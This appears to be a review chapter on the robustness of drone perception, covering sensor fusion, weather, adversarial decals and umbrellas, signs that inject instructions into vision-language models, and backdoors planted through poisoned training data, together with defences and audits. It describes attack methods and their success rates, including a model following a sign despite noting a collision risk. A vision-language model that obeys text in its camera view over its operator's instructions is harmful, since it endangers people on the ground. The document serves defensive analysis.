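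Colour and thermal images from a drone are hard to combine. The two cameras sit side by side and the drone vibrates, so their images rarely line up, and the offset varies across the picture. A pixel at the edge of a road may therefore combine the colour of asphalt with the temperature of grass. *Graph-based Semantic Calibration Network for Unaligned UAV RGBT Image Semantic Segmentation* describes a network designed to correct these offsets internally.

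Depth can help too, depending on how the network uses it. In tests by Barbato and colleagues on real photographs, feeding colour and depth into one network together raised mIoU from 42% to 48%, while running two separate networks and merging their results lowered it to 26%. Software estimated the depth values from the colour images, so real fog or darkness would degrade both. A separate depth sensor might avoid this, but the experiment didn't include one.

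### Adapting to new conditions

A network can also adjust to unfamiliar images without labels. Barbato and colleagues took a network trained in simulation and trained it further on unlabelled real photographs, rewarding confident predictions. The best version raised average mIoU from 42% to 47%, with gains of about 5 points at night and in fog. A simpler version lowered the score in fog from 38% to 36%, probably in part because the reward encourages confident predictions whether or not they are right.

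All of this took place before testing, on a powerful computer. Adapting during a flight would be harder, and the available results are modest. Song and colleagues list one method, TMPA, that adapts to the test images as it runs. It scores 46% on clean UAVid images, about the same as the best older method that doesn't adapt, and well below SAM 3 with chosen prompts. Adapting in flight also complicates safety testing, because the network in use at the end of the flight is not quite the same as the one the engineers tested.

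### Do simulated distortions predict real weather?

Much of the evidence in this section comes from simulated damage to images, so its relevance depends on how well simulation predicts performance in real bad weather. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, using street scenes photographed from cars. They ran many segmentation networks on artificially distorted images and on real images taken in fog, rain, snow and at night, then checked whether the networks that did well on one set also did well on the other.

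| Simulated distortion | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 distortions | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the simulated scores predict the real ones perfectly. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average correlation that simulated distortions can reliably stand in for real ones when comparing networks, but this is hard to accept for fog. A correlation of 0.349 means that scores on simulated fog account for only about 12% of the variation in scores on real fog, and simulated frost was a better guide. Night is even harder to imitate by changing an image's brightness, because real night scenes also contain street lamps, headlights and lit windows.

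Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the loss, so a simulation could rank the networks correctly and still make all of them look much too good. HazyDet suggests that this happens with drones. One detector trained on thousands of images with simulated fog scored 49.5 on new images with simulated fog, but 25.6 on real foggy photographs. Further training on 400 real photographs raised the score on real fog to 35.6. The real and simulated images show different scenes, so fog may not explain the whole gap.

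In AegisBench, simulated darkness was more useful for revealing failures than for finding ways to fix them. The detectors failed on both simulated and real night images. Training on mildly darkened images raised recall by 0.06 to 0.19 in the darkest simulated condition, but Vinaykumar and Kamasani found that the improvement did not carry over to the real night photographs.

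## Can objects or signs in the scene mislead a drone?

An adversarial input is an object, pattern or text designed to make a perception system make a mistake. Printed sheets on car roofs, patterned umbrellas and signs on buildings have each misled some drone software, though mostly in simulation or on stored images, and the results vary greatly from one network to another.

### What the attacker knows and can reach

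An attacker can increase a network's errors by adjusting the image, much as engineers reduce them during training by adjusting the network's internal numbers. Each pixel may change too little for a person to notice, but the network combines many thousands of pixels, so the small changes can add up to a wrong answer.

An attacker who has a copy of the network can calculate which changes do the most harm. An attacker without one has to learn from the system's responses, or design the attack on a different network and hope that it also works on the target. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, measured this difference for vision-language models. Faint changes to an image, calculated for one model, made that model follow the attacker's instruction in 85 to 94% of cases. The same approach worked on a second model in 3 to 14% of cases and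 on GPT-4o in at most about 1%.

It also matters whether the attacker can alter the image itself or only place something in front of the camera. In *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) attack drone trackers that save power by running a layer of the network only if a score exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, an invisible change to the image can switch the layer off by lowering the score from 0.501 to 0.499. *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (2026) reports that an attack on SAM 3, a general segmentation model, succeeds whether the user specifies the target by a point, a box or a phrase.

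Both attacks change pixels after the camera has recorded them. Someone who could do that during a flight would already have broken into the drone or its video link, and could probably cause a crash more simply. An attacker who places an object in view needs no such access, but the object has to work despite imperfect printing and changes in sunlight, distance and viewing angle.

### Decals that hide vehicles from segmentation

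*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) reviews earlier work in which researchers misled neural networks with printed patterns, hiding people from detectors and disguising road signs. Most of the aerial studies also target detectors. One earlier team attacked aerial segmentation, corrupting one class while keeping accuracy on the others within 2% of normal, but it altered pixels in stored images rather than placing a printed pattern in the scene.

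Shrestha and colleagues tested a decal 2 metres square on the roof of a vehicle in a simulated city. They designed it with full knowledge of one segmentation network, SegFormer-B0, and one detector, then tried it on eleven models. The test images show a box truck and two pickups from heights of about 20 to 60 metres. They counted an attack as successful if the model found the vehicle without the decal but missed it with the decal. For segmentation, finding a vehicle meant an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5.

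Any large object on a roof might confuse a network, so the researchers also tested an ordinary design of the same size. The table gives the share of vehicles lost in the main run, which used colours that a printer could produce.

| Model | Adversarial decal | Ordinary decal | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | 77% | 17% | 60 |
| FCN-R50 | 19% | 1% | 18 |
| SegFormer-B0 (fully known) | 13% | 0% | 13 |
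| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | 6% | 1% | 5 |
| UPerNet-Swin-T | 4% | 0% | 4 |
| SegFormer-B2 | 2% | 0% | 2 |
| CLIPSeg, asked for "a car" | 43% | 33% | 11 |
| Four object detectors | 3–5% | 1–5% | 2 or less |

The decal's effect depended more on the choice of network than on the attacker's knowledge of it. The decal did far more damage to DeepLabv3, which played no part in its design, than to the network it was designed for. The researchers had trained the first six networks in the table on images from the same simulated city, which may have helped the attack work across networks. Even so, SegFormer-B2, a larger network from the target's family, was almost unaffected.

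The network may still correctly label part of a vehicle that this test counts as lost, and a planner that keeps 3 metres away from every vehicle pixel could then avoid it. The success rate also doesn't show whether the mislabelled pixels received a label that marks a safe landing surface, such as grass, or another label that would keep the drone away.

Distance limits how much of a decal's detail a drone can see. At the scale used to design the decal, one pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, so the whole decal is about 36 pixels wide and the camera averages away any finer detail. The printed colours were also, on average, 46% less vivid than requested. Over repeated runs, limiting the design to printable colours made the attack more effective against three of the six networks with fixed classes, but less effective against CLIPSeg and two detectors.

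The researchers then printed small decals, stuck them on die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from proportionally shorter distances. None of the decals worked. The researchers calculate from this that the true success rate is probably below 13.3%, which corresponds to 21 failed attempts. But the simulation had predicted a success rate of only 12.1%, and at that rate all 21 attempts would fail about 7% of the time, so the test doesn't show whether printing ruined the attack.

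### From a wrong image to a wrong flight

A flying drone operates in a closed loop, in which the network's output can affect the drone's movements and so change the next camera image. Tests on stored images lack this feedback. A pattern that misleads the network from 40 metres may fail at 20 because its apparent size and angle have changed. The planner may also filter out brief errors, so an attack may have to succeed in several images in a row. If an attack misled the network in 70% of images, independently each time, it would succeed in four consecutive images only 24% of the time (0.7⁴). The real figure would probably be higher because successive images look alike.

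Movement can also make an attack stronger. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *FlyTrap* with drones that follow a person. The user marks the person in the first image, and a tracking network draws a box around them in each later one. Many such drones use the size of the box to control their distance instead of measuring it directly. They fly forwards when the box gets smaller and backwards when it gets bigger.

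A person 1.8 metres tall appears 150 pixels high at 12 metres in the example camera used earlier for cables. If this person opens a patterned umbrella and the tracker locks on to a part of it only 75 pixels high, the drone responds as if the person had moved away. It flies forwards until the box is 150 pixels high again, at 6 metres from the person.

Halving both the height and width of the box therefore halves the distance. Halving the box's area would bring the drone only to 71% of its original distance. The paper defines the shrinkage by area but uses lengths in its formula, so it doesn't clearly distinguish these two cases.

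If the tracker keeps following the same part of the umbrella, the drone stops at the new distance. Xie and colleagues also designed patterns that make the tracker follow a smaller and smaller part of the umbrella as the drone approaches, so that the drone keeps moving closer.

Researchers tested umbrellas against four tracking networks whose workings they knew fully, starting the drone from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres. With the two umbrellas designed to keep drawing the drone closer, it ended up within half a metre in every trial. With the four simpler umbrellas, it came within 6 metres in nearly every trial but never within half a metre.

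The 100% success rate comes from trials in which, instead of flying the drone, a person carried it towards the umbrella for safety until the box had returned to its original size. These trials test the tracker at each distance, but not the effects of wind or braking, or the risk of losing the target during a fast approach. The location and person were also the same as in the videos used to design the patterns. Success at the paper's easiest threshold, 9 metres, means little because some trials started closer than that.

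The tests on three commercial drones were real flights, and the researchers had no access to the drones' software.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m (crash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | – | – | 8 of 10 |

A net gun can catch a drone from nine metres away, and the researchers caught the Mini 4 Pro this way. They suspect that the Mini has a check on the tracker's output that the two lighter drones lack. The Mini did not crash in ten flights, but that is too few to show that it is safe from crashes, because a true crash rate of up to about 26% would be compatible with this result.

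Only one of the umbrellas, a simpler one whose pattern resembles a standing person, worked on the commercial drones. A plain black umbrella had no effect in ten tests, which is good evidence that the pattern matters and that the umbrella doesn't work just by hiding the person. The attack works only for the person being followed, who has to notice the drone and point the umbrella at it. In simulation, the effect weakened markedly once the umbrella pointed 30 degrees away from the camera.

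Someone who misleads a tracking drone may have a good reason. Xie and colleagues point out that stalkers use these drones as well as police, and a victim might want to bring one down. The researchers reported the weakness to the manufacturers before publishing.

### Signs that a drone can read

Unlike a segmentation network with a fixed list of classes, a vision-language model can understand signs, which gives it another weakness. It receives the operator's instructions as text, but it also processes any words in the camera image and can't reliably distinguish those words from the operator's instructions. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) emphasises that an attacker can therefore influence such a model through its surroundings, without access to its text input.

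Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested whether signs and lettering can mislead simulated drones. In a landing task, a model has to choose the safer of two rooftops, one empty and one crowded. The attacker puts a sign on the crowded roof. In a tracking task, a detector finds all the cars in view, and a vision-language model decides which one is the police car the drone is looking for. The attacker puts lettering on an ordinary car.

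The attacker in these tests knows the instructions given to the model but not its internal workings. An automated search used one set of images to choose the wording and colours of each sign, and the researchers then tested the same signs on new images. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Task and model | Original images, no sign | Original images, with sign | New images, no sign | New images, with sign |
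|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, GPT-4o | 0% | 72.8% | 0% | 71.4% |
| Landing, InternVL2.5 | 15.5% | 66.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Tracking, GPT-4o | 0% | 92.0% | 0% | 91.0% |
| Tracking, InternVL2.5 | 14.5% | 92.5% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

The paper's introduction gives a higher figure for tracking, 95.5%, which doesn't appear in the detailed results. InternVL2.5 chose the crowded roof fairly often even without the sign, so the sign accounts for only about 30 of its 52 points on new images.

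The words were more effective than an abstract pattern. On a third model, a pattern covering 5.5% of the image changed the landing choice in only 10% of cases, and one covering 64% changed it in 40%. Colour also affected the results, and with GPT-4o, signs in plain colours succeeded in about a quarter of the landing tests.

These results come from separate images, but Burbano and colleagues also ran closed-loop landings in a flight simulator, where a drone had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof, but when a sign on the debris-covered roof declared it safe, the drone went there in 92% of runs. The attack worked despite changes in height, angle and light during the approach. They don't report the number of runs.

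The only physical tests used a small ground vehicle. The researchers used its camera to photograph printed signs in a corridor blocked by another vehicle. GPT-4o produced a command to drive on in 88% of cases when the sign was on the other vehicle and 93% when it was beside the route, compared with 4% without a sign. For InternVL2.5 the figures were 54%, 42% and 17%. One GPT-4o output included a warning that the vehicle could hit something if it moved forward, followed by a command to proceed because the sign suggested this was safe. The work included no equivalent test with a real drone, so we don't know how well a rooftop sign would work from the air.

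The models are also old. In Chang and colleagues' tests, plain text placed in images mostly had no effect on the newer GPT-5. That protects it from misleading signs, but nearly all the useful ones had no effect either.

### How realistic is the threat?

Researchers disagree about how much these attacks matter outside the laboratory. Shrestha and colleagues cite one team that put patches on and around real cars and reported that they worked against an overhead detector. A second team concluded that attacks from above are much harder than earlier work had suggested, and a third found a large gap between digital and printed patches. The failed decals on the model vehicles add some support to the two more sceptical teams.

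FlyTrap is the strongest evidence that objects can mislead drones, because it worked on products that anyone can buy. But a tracking drone is an unusually easy target because it keeps its camera on the attacker, often from a few metres away, and adjusts its position according to a single bounding box. A landing drone sees a roof decal from much further away and combines many images, so FlyTrap's success is weak evidence that a decal would mislead it.

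An attacker who only wants to stop a drone doesn't need to study its neural network. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) describes how radio jamming can cut a drone's control link and how false satellite signals can mislead it about its position. Civilian satellite signals are unencrypted, jamming equipment is easy to get, and modest interference has forced commercial drones into their emergency procedures.

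This argument is weaker for signs, because an attacker using them needs neither radio equipment nor a copy of the model. The main uncertainty is how many drones will let a vision-language model decide where to fly or land, since only those drones are exposed to this attack. Investigators have not linked any of the accidents described earlier to deliberate deception, but the attack succeeded often enough in simulation that operators should test for it before flying such drones near the public.

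### Checking for consistency over time

Designers can check whether the tracker's output is plausible from one image to the next. Xie and colleagues tested two such defences on recorded video. PercepGuard checks whether the box has moved and changed shape like a pedestrian's over the last ten images. VOGUES compares the box with the output of a separate detector and checks the person's posture. They also designed umbrella patterns to evade each defence. The table shows how often each defence raised an alarm, averaged over four trackers.

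| Defence | No umbrella | Ordinary umbrella | Adversarial umbrella | Umbrella designed to evade the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | – | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

Both defences look useful only if the attacker doesn't know about them. Against one who does, VOGUES still raises an alarm about half the time, but it raises one even more often for an ordinary umbrella, so an operator would soon learn to ignore it. A third defence, VisionGuard, looks for sudden changes in the drone's own movement, but the umbrella pulls the drone in smoothly, as if the person were walking away. VisionGuard missed the attack at every setting tried, though this was a small simulated test with one attack sequence.

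SafeLand's filter has the same weakness, because an object could mislead the network from every angle and cause a lasting error, which the filter would reinforce. Broader monitors, which check whether a network's output can be trusted, have this problem too.

### Adding other sensors

Measuring distance directly would address the main weakness that FlyTrap exploits. If the box implies that the person is 12 metres away and a laser rangefinder measures 6, the drone can stop. Keeping a fixed minimum distance from any object would prevent a crash even if the tracker were completely wrong, as long as the distance wasn't estimated from the same box. Xie and colleagues did not test this. They also cite an attack that uses projected light to mislead the paired cameras some drones use to measure depth, so those measurements could be wrong too.

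For landing, segmentation could serve as the second source of information. In the emergency-landing framework described earlier, segmentation narrows down the sites before the vision-language model chooses among them. If segmentation rules out the crowded roof, a sign there can't make the model choose it. But the segmentation network must first detect the people on the roof, which is harder from greater heights.

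At a prepared landing site, the operator can use the attackers' method to make the landing pad easier for a drone's network to locate. *Unadversarial Examples* (2020) describes a pad with a pattern calculated for this purpose. In simulated bad weather, the drone landed more reliably on this pad than on a standard one. A drone making an emergency landing usually won't have such a pad within reach.

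### Training on adversarial images

Adversarial training adds attacked images, with the correct labels, to the training set. In *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generate these images by first altering the pixels the network labels with the least confidence, then spreading the changes to pixels it labels with more confidence. Networks trained on these images resisted attacks better than those trained with earlier methods.

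Adversarial training is a sensible precaution for a segmentation network, but it protects best against attacks like those in the training set. Training on changes to stored pixels may not prepare a network for a printed decal in sunlight. Xie and colleagues knew of no adversarial training designed for trackers like those they attacked. Training a network to resist altered pixels also doesn't help when a model correctly reads a misleading sign and follows it.

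### Keeping text from giving orders

The simplest defence against misleading signs is to remove all text from the image or tell the model to ignore it. Burbano and colleagues argue that this would work only in very restricted settings, because some signs carry safety information. A drone that can't read "keep clear" loses one of the benefits of a vision-language model. A filter for suspicious English phrases would also be easy to evade, since the attack on a simulated driving system worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English.

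Chang and colleagues found that six existing defences also suppressed useful text. In their alternative, one model lists the instructions visible in the scene, a second classifies each as a legitimate warning or an attempt to take over, and a third makes the plan. With this method, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 97 to 100% of the useful instructions and at most 3.3% of the misleading ones.

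The judging step is essential. With only the first step, which draws attention to the text, Gemini followed 36% of the misleading instructions, up from 5.5% with no defence. Smaller models, which are the most likely to fit on a drone, also benefited less. With all three steps, DeepSeek-VL followed only 38% of the useful instructions.

These percentages appear to come from image-editing tasks, where a useful instruction might be a copyright warning, so they don't measure how well the method would work during a landing. The three steps would also take about eight seconds, based on the 2.7 seconds per answer measured earlier for a model running on a drone. A drone flying at 5 metres a second covers about 40 metres in that time.

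A stricter rule would let text make the drone more cautious but never less. A sign could then rule out a landing site, but the drone could approve one only from segmentation and distance measurements. An attacker could still put up false warnings until the drone ran out of places to land, but a false warning on an empty roof would no longer send it towards a crowd.

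## Can poisoned training data plant hidden errors?

The decals and signs in the previous section exploit weaknesses that a network already has, but someone who can alter the training data can create new ones. This is called data poisoning. The form that matters most for safety is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is in view. Researchers have repeatedly planted backdoors in segmentation networks, but nearly always with satellite, aircraft or street images.

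### How a network learns a backdoor

During training, software compares the network's predictions with labels that people have supplied and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the difference. If the labels are false, the network learns to reproduce them.

Suppose an attacker adds a small black line to one training image in ten and, in those images only, changes the label of every tree pixel to "building". Training now reduces the sum of two errors:

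total error = error against true labels on clean images + error against false labels on images with the line

A network that always labels trees correctly does badly on the second part, and one that always labels them as buildings does badly on the first. The total is lowest if the network learns to label trees as buildings only when the line is present. Ordinary test images don't contain the line, so the test score stays normal.

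The trigger doesn't have to touch the object. Segmentation networks use the surroundings to decide what each pixel shows. In *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation*, Lan, Gu and colleagues (2023) used this to make networks mislabel a whole class when a trigger appeared elsewhere in the image. Such a backdoor could let a mark beside a road make a landing drone's map show the road as grass. The mark would stay in view as the drone descended, so SafeLand's filter would reinforce the error.

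### Tests on overhead images

Bishoff, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, gave an early demonstration of data poisoning on overhead images in *Quantifying the robustness of deep multispectral segmentation models against natural perturbations*. They altered 10% of the training images by adding either a black line, a trigger taken from *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Semantic Segmentation Models* (2021), or a black square. Both triggers were meant to make the model label foliage as "building".

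Plants reflect near-infrared light strongly, so an extra near-infrared channel might have helped the network recognise foliage despite the trigger. The table shows how often each attack produced the intended wrong label.

| Attack | Colour only | Near-infrared only | Both, combined early | Both, combined late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black line | 92.4% | 92.1% | 93.2% | 93.7% |
| Black square | 93.1% | 92.8% | 93.2% | 92.8% |
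| Texture, labels unchanged | 90.5% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

Adding near-infrared made no useful difference. The study doesn't report how often an unpoisoned network makes the same mistake, but the colour network trained on clean data had an IoU of 75% for foliage, so it missed at most about a quarter of foliage pixels. Ordinary error therefore can't explain a rate above 90%.

In the third attack, the researchers replaced the buildings in some training images with a picture of foliage but left all the labels unchanged, so the foliage was labelled "building". When they pasted the same foliage into new images, the network labelled about 90% of it as building. They compare the altered images to rooftop gardens. This attack is harder to spot in an audit because foliage labelled "building" could be a correctly labelled green roof.

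The study's overall "mean IoU" scores can't be compared with the class averages used elsewhere in drone research, because they pool the pixels of all classes. Each wrong pixel then counts once as a false positive and once as a false negative, so if *a* is the share of correct pixels, the pooled score is *a*/(2 − *a*). The clean colour network got 86.5% of pixels right, which gives 76.2%, almost exactly the 76.1% in the paper. The score therefore gives no information beyond pixel accuracy.

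On clean images, the network poisoned with the line scored 84.1%, eight points higher than the unpoisoned one. Chance can't account for this gap, since five training runs of the clean network differed by only about 0.2 points. False labels are unlikely to have improved the network, so the two tests may have differed in some way that the paper doesn't explain. The network poisoned with the texture scored 76.7%, close to the unpoisoned network's score, which is more believable evidence that a poisoned network can look normal.

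The study used satellite images with pixels 30 to 70 centimetres wide, so the 50-pixel-wide square would measure 15 to 35 metres across on the ground. At the 2.5 centimetres per pixel of the drone camera described at the start, it would measure 1.25 metres, small enough for someone to lay out on a lawn. The error in this study would also do little harm to a landing drone, because the drone should avoid both trees and buildings. It would be dangerous if the model labelled roads or people as grass, but Bishoff and colleagues didn't test that.

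Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, had already used images taken from an aircraft, at a resolution closer to a drone's (9 centimetres per pixel). They altered 30% of the training images by faintly blending another picture into each one. When they did the same to test images, the networks mislabelled 85 to 87% of the pixels. With a simple patch as the trigger, the figure was only 16 to 19%, and some of that was ordinary error, because any wrong pixel counted as a success for the attack. An attacker can't blend a picture into a real landscape, so using this trigger in flight would require access to the drone's image stream.

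### Newer attacks on segmentation

*Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of backdoors on street images taken from cars. The table shows the share of targeted pixels that received the attacker's label.

| Intended error when the trigger appears | 5% of training images altered | 20% altered |
|---|---|---|
| Cars become people | 89% | 94% |
| Cars become road | 88% | 94% |
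| Road becomes cars | 93% | 98% |
| Sidewalk becomes road | 90% | 93% |
| Only the marked car becomes road | 85% | 91% |
| Marked cars become road, but only if they are red | 86% | 92% |

The last two are particularly hard to find by testing. A tester who happened to put the right mark on a blue car would see nothing wrong.

The attack in the fourth row, which confuses one surface with another, is the closest to labeling a road as grass. It needed several marks to work well. One mark in the image changed the labels of 49% of the sidewalk pixels, and five marks changed 93%.

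The attack was less effective on rare classes. It made the model label 94% of car pixels as road, but only 75% of person pixels, 41% of motorcycle pixels and 1% of train pixels. The researchers attribute the result for trains to the small number of examples. People are rare in drone images too, which might offer some protection.

The attacks sometimes greatly reduced accuracy on clean images. The main network's mIoU fell only from 63.2% to between 62.6% and 63.1%, but that of another network, PSPNet, fell from 58.9% to as low as 49.1%. The larger drop is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the attacks largely preserve normal performance. A developer might notice a ten-point loss, but only by comparing the network with one trained on unpoisoned data.

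Zhang and colleagues also recreated the black-line attack, but it mislabelled 18% of the targeted pixels, compared with 92 to 94% in the satellite study. The two studies used different images, networks and classes, so the success rate in one experiment poorly predicts how well the attack would work on a drone.

In *ConSeg*, Abbasi, Gong and colleagues (2025) used an ordinary object as the trigger, such as a motorcycle cut out of one street image and pasted into others. They adjusted the false labels to imitate the usual surroundings of the target class, which made the error easier to learn. With 10% of the training images altered, the poisoned networks mislabelled 94 to 100% of the targeted pixels across three datasets. The targets included people and cyclists, which are rare in the images, so rarity doesn't reliably protect a class. The main results don't include an unpoisoned network for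 comparison, so they don't show how much the attack reduced normal accuracy.

Motorcycles that looked different from the one used in training triggered the error almost as reliably, even when they came from another dataset. This makes the attack more practical, but possibly also easier to discover. If real motorcycles trigger the error as reliably as pasted ones, it should appear in ordinary test images that contain motorcycles.

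### Would a trigger work from the air?

Both studies added their triggers to stored images. A physical trigger has to work from the wide range of heights and angles at which a drone may see it.

Most physical tests involve object detectors at ground level, and the results are mixed. *Detector Collapse* (2024) reports that fixed patterns became much less reliable as the camera's angle changed and its distance varied between 1 and 5 metres, while a real basketball worked better. In *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022), a detector stopped reporting people who wore a particular T-shirt, and the effect held up in 19 real videos with changes in distance, angle and lighting. *DETOUR* (2026) found that a patch loses its effect when it appears far from the image positions used in training, which would be likely with a moving drone. Altering more data doesn't necessarily help the attacker. *BadDet+* (2026)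 found that earlier attacks on detectors still failed in some cases even with many more poisoned images.

There is little evidence from drone images. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) includes an aerial drone dataset, on which the attacks aim to make a detector miss cars or report other objects as cars. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes an earlier drone backdoor that affected how a group of drones divided computing tasks, not what their cameras detected.

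The research literature appears to contain no confirmed case of a backdoor in the perception system of a deployed drone. This is only mildly reassuring, because a backdoor leaves no physical damage and investigators could easily record a crash it caused as unexplained.

### Where a drone developer is exposed

The most obvious way to introduce poisoned data is through a public dataset. Bishoff and colleagues point out that researchers often download data from unregulated sources. Drone datasets are also small, so altering 5% of VDD's 400 images would mean altering only 20. Twenty images may be too few to plant a reliable backdoor, because 5% of the street images came to several hundred. Small datasets are easier to inspect, but a developer may combine several, as SafeLand's developers did.

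Labelling images is slow, so developers have a reason to pay outside firms to do it. Even if someone at such a firm can change only the labels, they could plant a backdoor by mislabelling images that contain an everyday object, which would then serve as the trigger. Automatic labelling software adds a different risk, because any error or backdoor in the labelling model can pass into the network trained on its labels.

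Downloaded model weights, the internal numbers of an already trained network, are harder to inspect than images. Most drone developers start from published weights and continue training on their own images, a step called fine-tuning. A survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, describes attacks in which a backdoor in published weights survives fine-tuning and passes to the new model, even if the developer's own data is clean. Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors in a small version of SAM 2, a general model and the predecessor of SAM 3. These backdoors erased, distorted or invented outlines with a success rate of about 91%. The researchers did the poisoning themselves, so the result is not evidence that the weights Meta published contain a backdoor.

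Images from a working fleet are another source of training data. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that attackers can tamper with a road vehicle's data while it is being collected. A drone operator's upload link and storage need protection for the same reason. A person on the ground could also show an object to passing drones in the hope that the images end up in the training set. This alone does little, because the images still need false labels. It becomes a bigger concern if the fleet's current network labels the images and nobody checks the labels.

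Adding a second sensor doesn't remove the risk of poisoning if a learned model interprets its data. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes poisoning attacks on lidar segmentation and 3D object detection, and notes that nobody has proposed a dedicated defence.

### Records and label audits

A developer can record where each image, label and set of weights came from, who changed it and when. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, shows whether the file has changed since its publisher released it, but not whether it was poisoned before then.

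Label audits can catch most of the attacks above, because those attacks depend on plainly wrong labels, such as a cyclist labelled as road, that a person can spot by comparing the image with its labels. If an attacker has altered 5% of the images, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one altered image. If only 1% are altered, the sample needs about 300 images for the same chance.

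The reviewer still has to notice the error, and a single review of the drone damage maps missed many. The reviewer also has to recognise it as more than carelessness, so audits would work better if reviewers compared errors across images. For example, ten cyclists labelled as road can look like sloppy work if no one notices that all ten pictures also contain a motorcycle.

Automated inspection does not yet reliably catch poisoned images. In the *ConSeg* study, three AI chatbots flagged 60 to 100% of the images in which the trigger was a conspicuous cartoon logo, but none of those in which it was a pasted motorcycle.

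### Searching a trained network for triggers

A developer who has only the finished network can check it for backdoors by using software to search, for each pair of classes, for the smallest pattern that makes the network label one as the other. Making the network label every road as grass should take a large or elaborate pattern, unless it has a matching backdoor, in which case a small mark should be enough. An unusually small pattern is therefore suspicious. The method is slow because 20 classes, for example, give 380 ordered pairs to search (20 × 19).

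Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, summarise a multi-year US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors. They describe this kind of search as arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. A faster alternative, looking for statistical oddities in the weights, works much less well on large networks. They also warn that methods developed for one type of AI often fail on another.

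That warning applies to drones. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a leading search method for object detectors fails when the attack doesn't link one specific class to another. A search for small patterns could also miss a motorcycle used as a trigger, or a mark that causes errors only on red cars. Neither *Poisoning the Pixels* nor *ConSeg* tested a trigger search, so their poor results for other defences don't show whether one would have worked.

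### Removing a backdoor

Zhang and colleagues tested six defences against their attacks. Three are meant to weaken the backdoor, and the other three are meant to detect images that contain a trigger.

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the network further on clean images | 49–58% of targeted pixels still mislabelled |
| Pruning | Switches off the least active parts of the network | 89–98% still mislabelled |
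| ABL | Sets aside training images that the network learns suspiciously | 78–91% still mislabelled |
| STRIP | Checks whether predictions stay oddly stable when the image changes | Found 4–11% of trigger images |
| TeCo | Compares the effects of 15 kinds of distortion | Found 12–38% |
| Beatrix | Looks for unusual activity inside the network | Found 0–12%, but 55% for sidewalk to road |

Fine-tuning helped most, but it needed a lot of clean data. The result in the table used a clean set equal to 10% of the data, while a 1% set made almost no difference. The *ConSeg* attack was more resistant, with a success rate above 80% even after fine-tuning with 20%. STRIP and TeCo also failed against it, as did a check for unusual fine detail in the image.

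Most of these defences were designed for networks that give a whole image one label, and the researchers who built the attacks adapted the defences to segmentation. Defences designed for segmentation might do better. For now, a developer who finds a backdoor can't assume that further training has removed it, and Reese and colleagues likewise describe complete removal as an unsolved problem. Discarding the network and training a new one from trusted weights and data is safer but more expensive.

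### Tests by an independent party

Developers often test a network on images from the same source as the training images, so a fault in that source may also affect the test. An outside tester can remove this shared weakness by collecting and labeling new images. Reese and colleagues recommend that a dedicated team or certification body test AI models before they go into critical systems.

An independent test can still miss a backdoor, because the tester doesn't know the trigger. Testers can improve their chances by placing everyday objects and simple marks in a scene and checking whether labels elsewhere in the image change. They can also report results separately for images that contain particular objects. Neither method can cover every possible trigger, so a clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor without ruling one out.

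### Mistakes that nobody intended

A network can learn a false rule even if no one has tampered with its training data. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans" and give the example of a network whose training images always show cows on grass, and which learns to rely on the background. Similarly, a drone's network might miss someone lying on a lawn if its training images showed people only on paved ground.

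Labelling errors can have the same effect if they are consistent, since random errors partly cancel out. Suppose a labelling firm tells its staff to mark whole lawns as grass, including any narrow paths across them. The network learns to label paths as grass, and if the same firm labelled the test images, the error is scored as correct. As with a backdoor, the test result looks normal, but the drone treats a path with cyclists on it as a landing place.

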